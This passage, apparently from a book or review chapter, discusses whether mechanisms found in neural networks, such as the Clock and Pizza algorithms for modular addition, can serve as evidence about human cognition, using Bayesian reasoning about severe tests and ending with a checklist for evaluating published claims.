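| 10 + 3 = 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The Pizza algorithm fails when the numbers are opposite each other, because the halfway point is then the centre of the circle whatever the sum. The networks made up for this with several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so pairs far apart on one circle were closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, and the complete network got them all right.

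The algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied how far a network could use attention, from giving every input the same weight to weighting inputs freely. Networks with little attention tended to learn the Pizza algorithm, while those with more tended to learn the Clock. In wider networks, the shift to the Clock came at higher levels of attention. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only about 34% of one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and between 6% and 12% of deeper networks did.

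A psychologist couldn't distinguish a Clock network from a Pizza network by their answers, since both were always right. But the Pizza algorithm implies that numbers far apart on a circle are harder to add, which would matter if people made errors or took longer on such pairs. Someone who had trained only one network and found the Clock would have missed that prediction.

### Are they really two algorithms?

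Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They took two of Zhong and colleagues' own networks, one of each supposed kind, and analysed whole groups of neurons together. In the first layer after attention, both networks had the halfway-point arrangement, and two directions explained more than 99% of the variation in each group. The supposed Clock network also responded more strongly when the two numbers were close together, which was meant to be the mark of the Pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

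Zhong and colleagues had also measured a difference in the networks' outputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that support for the right answer doesn't depend on the distance between the numbers, the Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. A shared first layer weakens the case for calling the two networks' solutions different algorithms, but the difference in outputs remains. Not every network had the same first layer. One that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, arranged them in a doughnut shape.

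*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a more abstract description that covers both solutions. It resembles finding a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each group of neurons in the networks similarly narrows down the possible answers, though only approximately, and the output combines the groups. The number of groups grows roughly with the logarithm of the size of the clock, as the theory predicts.

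Whether two networks share a solution depends partly on the level of description. A more abstract description fits more networks, but it gives psychologists less to test. It may omit the details that would distinguish it from another theory of how people think. For example, "narrow down the answer in several ways and combine the results" doesn't by itself imply that numbers on opposite sides of a circle are hard to add.

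He and colleagues found variation even among networks with the same architecture and training data. They examined ten training runs of one language model, which differed only in their random seeds, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. All ten models were between 91% and 99% accurate. In two of them, swapping the activity of a single attention head was enough to determine the answer on more than 90% of prompts. It took two heads in four models and three heads in another three. In the last model, the smallest set they found had five heads.

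The number of heads also changed during training. In one run, it changed twelve times between saved versions of the model, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. Some of these changes may be trivial, since a head that falls from 91% to 89% no longer meets the 90% requirement. Three heads in one model might also share a job that a single head does in another. The results are therefore a good reason not to describe a solution by its heads, but weak evidence that the ten models used different algorithms. Yang and colleagues' three stages, which appeared in several families of models, are a more plausible example of a solution that generalises.

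### From matching behaviour to matching mechanism

Even if every network learned the same solution, people might use another. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, criticised the way researchers often reason from a model's performance to the mind. The argument they object to has this form:

1. If people use the network's mechanism, they will behave like the network.
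2. People behave like the network.
3. Therefore, people use the network's mechanism.

This is a fallacy called affirming the consequent, because the second statement could be true for some other reason. Neuroscientists know of a similar problem in brain imaging. If a brain region is active whenever people feel fear, its activity doesn't prove that someone is afraid, since the sound of a child laughing might activate it too.

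The reverse argument, from different behavior to different mechanisms, is valid. If sharing the network's mechanism would make people behave like the network, and they don't behave like it, then they don't share its mechanism. In practice, the first premise is rarely certain, because a mismatch may come from an unfair comparison, such as one in which only the human participants received instructions and practice.

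Guest and Martin are right that a match can't prove a shared mechanism, but few scientific conclusions are proven, and a match can still make a shared mechanism more probable. How much more probable depends on how likely the match would be without a shared mechanism.

### Prediction and explanation

Photographs of cats usually show both the shape of a cat and the texture of its fur. A network that relies on texture will therefore label most photographs the same way as a person who relies on shape. It will predict the person's answers well but will be wrong as an explanation of them. Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated the two cues with altered pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly identified the pictures by shape, while standard vision networks mostly used texture.

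Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers often claim that networks resemble people without severely testing the claim. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. The altered pictures are a more severe test of whether a network recognises objects by shape than ordinary photographs are, because a network that used texture would give different answers from one that used shape. Both networks would name ordinary photographs correctly.

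Bayes' rule gives the difference in numbers. Suppose that, before the test, there is a 0.3 probability that people share the network's mechanism, and a 0.9 chance of a match if they do. Let m be the chance of a match if they don't. After a match, the probability that they share the mechanism is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × m)

The result depends heavily on m:

| Chance of a match with an unshared mechanism | Probability of a shared mechanism after a match | After a mismatch |
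|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

A match raises the probability that the mechanism is shared from 0.3 to only 0.39 if unshared mechanisms match 60% of the time, but to 0.79 if they match 10% of the time. If a match is equally likely whether or not the mechanism is shared, the test gives no information. This is roughly the case when a network is tested on the kind of behaviour it was fitted to.

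The middle row also shows that a failure on an easy test can be more informative than a success. A failure lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.1, whereas a success raises it only to 0.39. A paper that reports many easy successes and mentions one failure in passing may therefore contain better evidence against a shared mechanism than for it.

Matches on several easy tests can add up to strong evidence if the tests are independent. With these numbers, between five and six matches on tests with m = 0.6 provide as much evidence as one match on a test with m = 0.1. But easy tests are often not independent. If a network names a thousand photographs correctly because of their texture, the thousandth success provides almost no new evidence about shape.

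Nobody can calculate m exactly, but researchers can estimate it roughly by testing networks that work differently. In the agreement experiment, for example, transformers also failed on the same inner verb, so that error was a less severe test of the LSTM's mechanism than it had seemed. Researchers can also raise m without noticing, by adjusting a model until it matches. The grid-cell dispute was partly about whether this had happened.

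### Do hard tasks leave fewer solutions?

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins are more optimistic about inferring a shared mechanism. They argue that the range of possible mechanisms shrinks as a task becomes more demanding, which they call the contravariance principle. They conclude that a network and a brain that both succeed at a hard task are more likely to have found similar solutions.

In the calculation above, the principle would justify starting with a higher probability. If a task is so hard that the starting probability is 0.6 instead of 0.3, a match on the easy test with m = 0.6 raises it to 0.69 instead of 0.39. Reasoning from the principle therefore isn't the fallacy that Guest and Martin describe, because it adds the premise that few other mechanisms could do the task. The strength of the argument depends on that premise.

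Modular addition is simple, so the variety that Zhong and colleagues found isn't a counterexample. A more serious difficulty is that the network and the brain have to be solving the same hard problem. A network that names photographs has a narrower task than an animal that must also grasp objects, avoid obstacles and recognise places. Networks and brains also have different resources. A transformer can easily use a solution that depends on perfect access to every earlier word in a passage, but a person can't. Making the reading task harder won't necessarily lead the transformer to a solution that works with limited memory.

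Brain recordings give mixed evidence on whether better performance leads networks towards the brain's solution. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that vision networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted activity in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, more accurately. But in 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that the trend had reversed, with newer and more accurate networks predicting activity in this area less well. The same reversal appears when the largest language models are used to predict reading times.

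These results suggest that networks become more like brains as they improve from poor to good performance, but not that the similarity keeps increasing as they improve further. This makes sense if, after a certain point, networks improve by using patterns that people ignore or can't detect.

Researchers usually measure how well a network matches a brain by finding the weighted sum of the network's units that best predicts each recording. Like a probe's accuracy, a good score is a reason to look for a shared mechanism but doesn't identify one, and it means little unless the researchers have limited which weighted sums they allow.

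In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that large networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are moving towards a common representation of the world. If they are right, researchers can be more confident that a solution isn't peculiar to one network. But the networks could still all differ from people in the same way, because they have similar architectures and learn from similar data.

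### Does the network have to resemble people?

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by claiming less. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model first as a source of hypotheses about the world. They don't assume the world works the same way, because a model may use a different process from the one that produced its training data. On this view, interpreting the network makes the hypothesis precise enough to predict something new, and researchers then need evidence from outside the network to support it.

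This answers Guest and Martin's objection, since nobody needs a valid argument to propose a hypothesis. It also lowers the standard for describing the network, because psychologists still learn something about people if a wrong description leads to a correct prediction about them. But the network's success then can't also count as evidence for the hypothesis. A rule that a theorist thought of without studying a network would deserve the same credit if it made the same successful predictions.

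Generating hypotheses is also a weak justification for expensive research unless the hypotheses are better than the ones psychologists would have thought of anyway. One advantage of networks is that a solution found in a working network can at least do the task, which isn't true of every idea a theorist writes down. Another is that the researcher can calculate what the solution predicts in new conditions and find out what errors would result from damaging each part.

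Even a network that doesn't resemble people can refute a theory about what is possible. Lake and Baroni's network, for example, counts against the theory that recombining words requires built-in rules, whether or not people learn in the same way. The theory's supporters can still hold that people have such rules, but not on the grounds that no other system could do the task.

The argument works only if the network lacks what the theory said was necessary. Checking for built-in rules is fairly easy, because the designers know what they put in. Checking that training didn't produce equivalent rules is much harder. A network can therefore be good evidence that a construct doesn't have to be innate, but poor evidence that the task can be done without it.

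The network must also meet the theory's conditions. A model that learns grammar from far more words than a child hears doesn't refute a claim about what can be learned from a child's experience.

### A checklist for published claims

Papers that interpret networks often switch between suggesting a hypothesis, proving that something is possible, and presenting evidence about people. A reader can check each of these claims separately.

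If the paper suggests a hypothesis about people:

- Do the researchers describe the solution in steps that a person could also carry out?
- Did the description predict the effects of interventions, and did it fail on an untrained network?
- Does it predict some behaviour that existing theories don't?

If the paper claims to prove that something is possible:

- Which theory said that it was impossible, and under what conditions?
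- Did the network meet those conditions, including any limit on its training data?
- Does the network lack the supposedly necessary ingredient, or did the researchers only fail to find it?

If the paper presents evidence about people:

- Did the researchers make the prediction before they saw the human data?
- Did they also decide beforehand how to connect the network's activity or output with what they measured in people?
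- Did people and the network have comparable instructions, practice and stimuli?
- Would a network or theory with a different mechanism probably have failed the test?
- Did other training runs, and preferably other architectures, lead to the same prediction?
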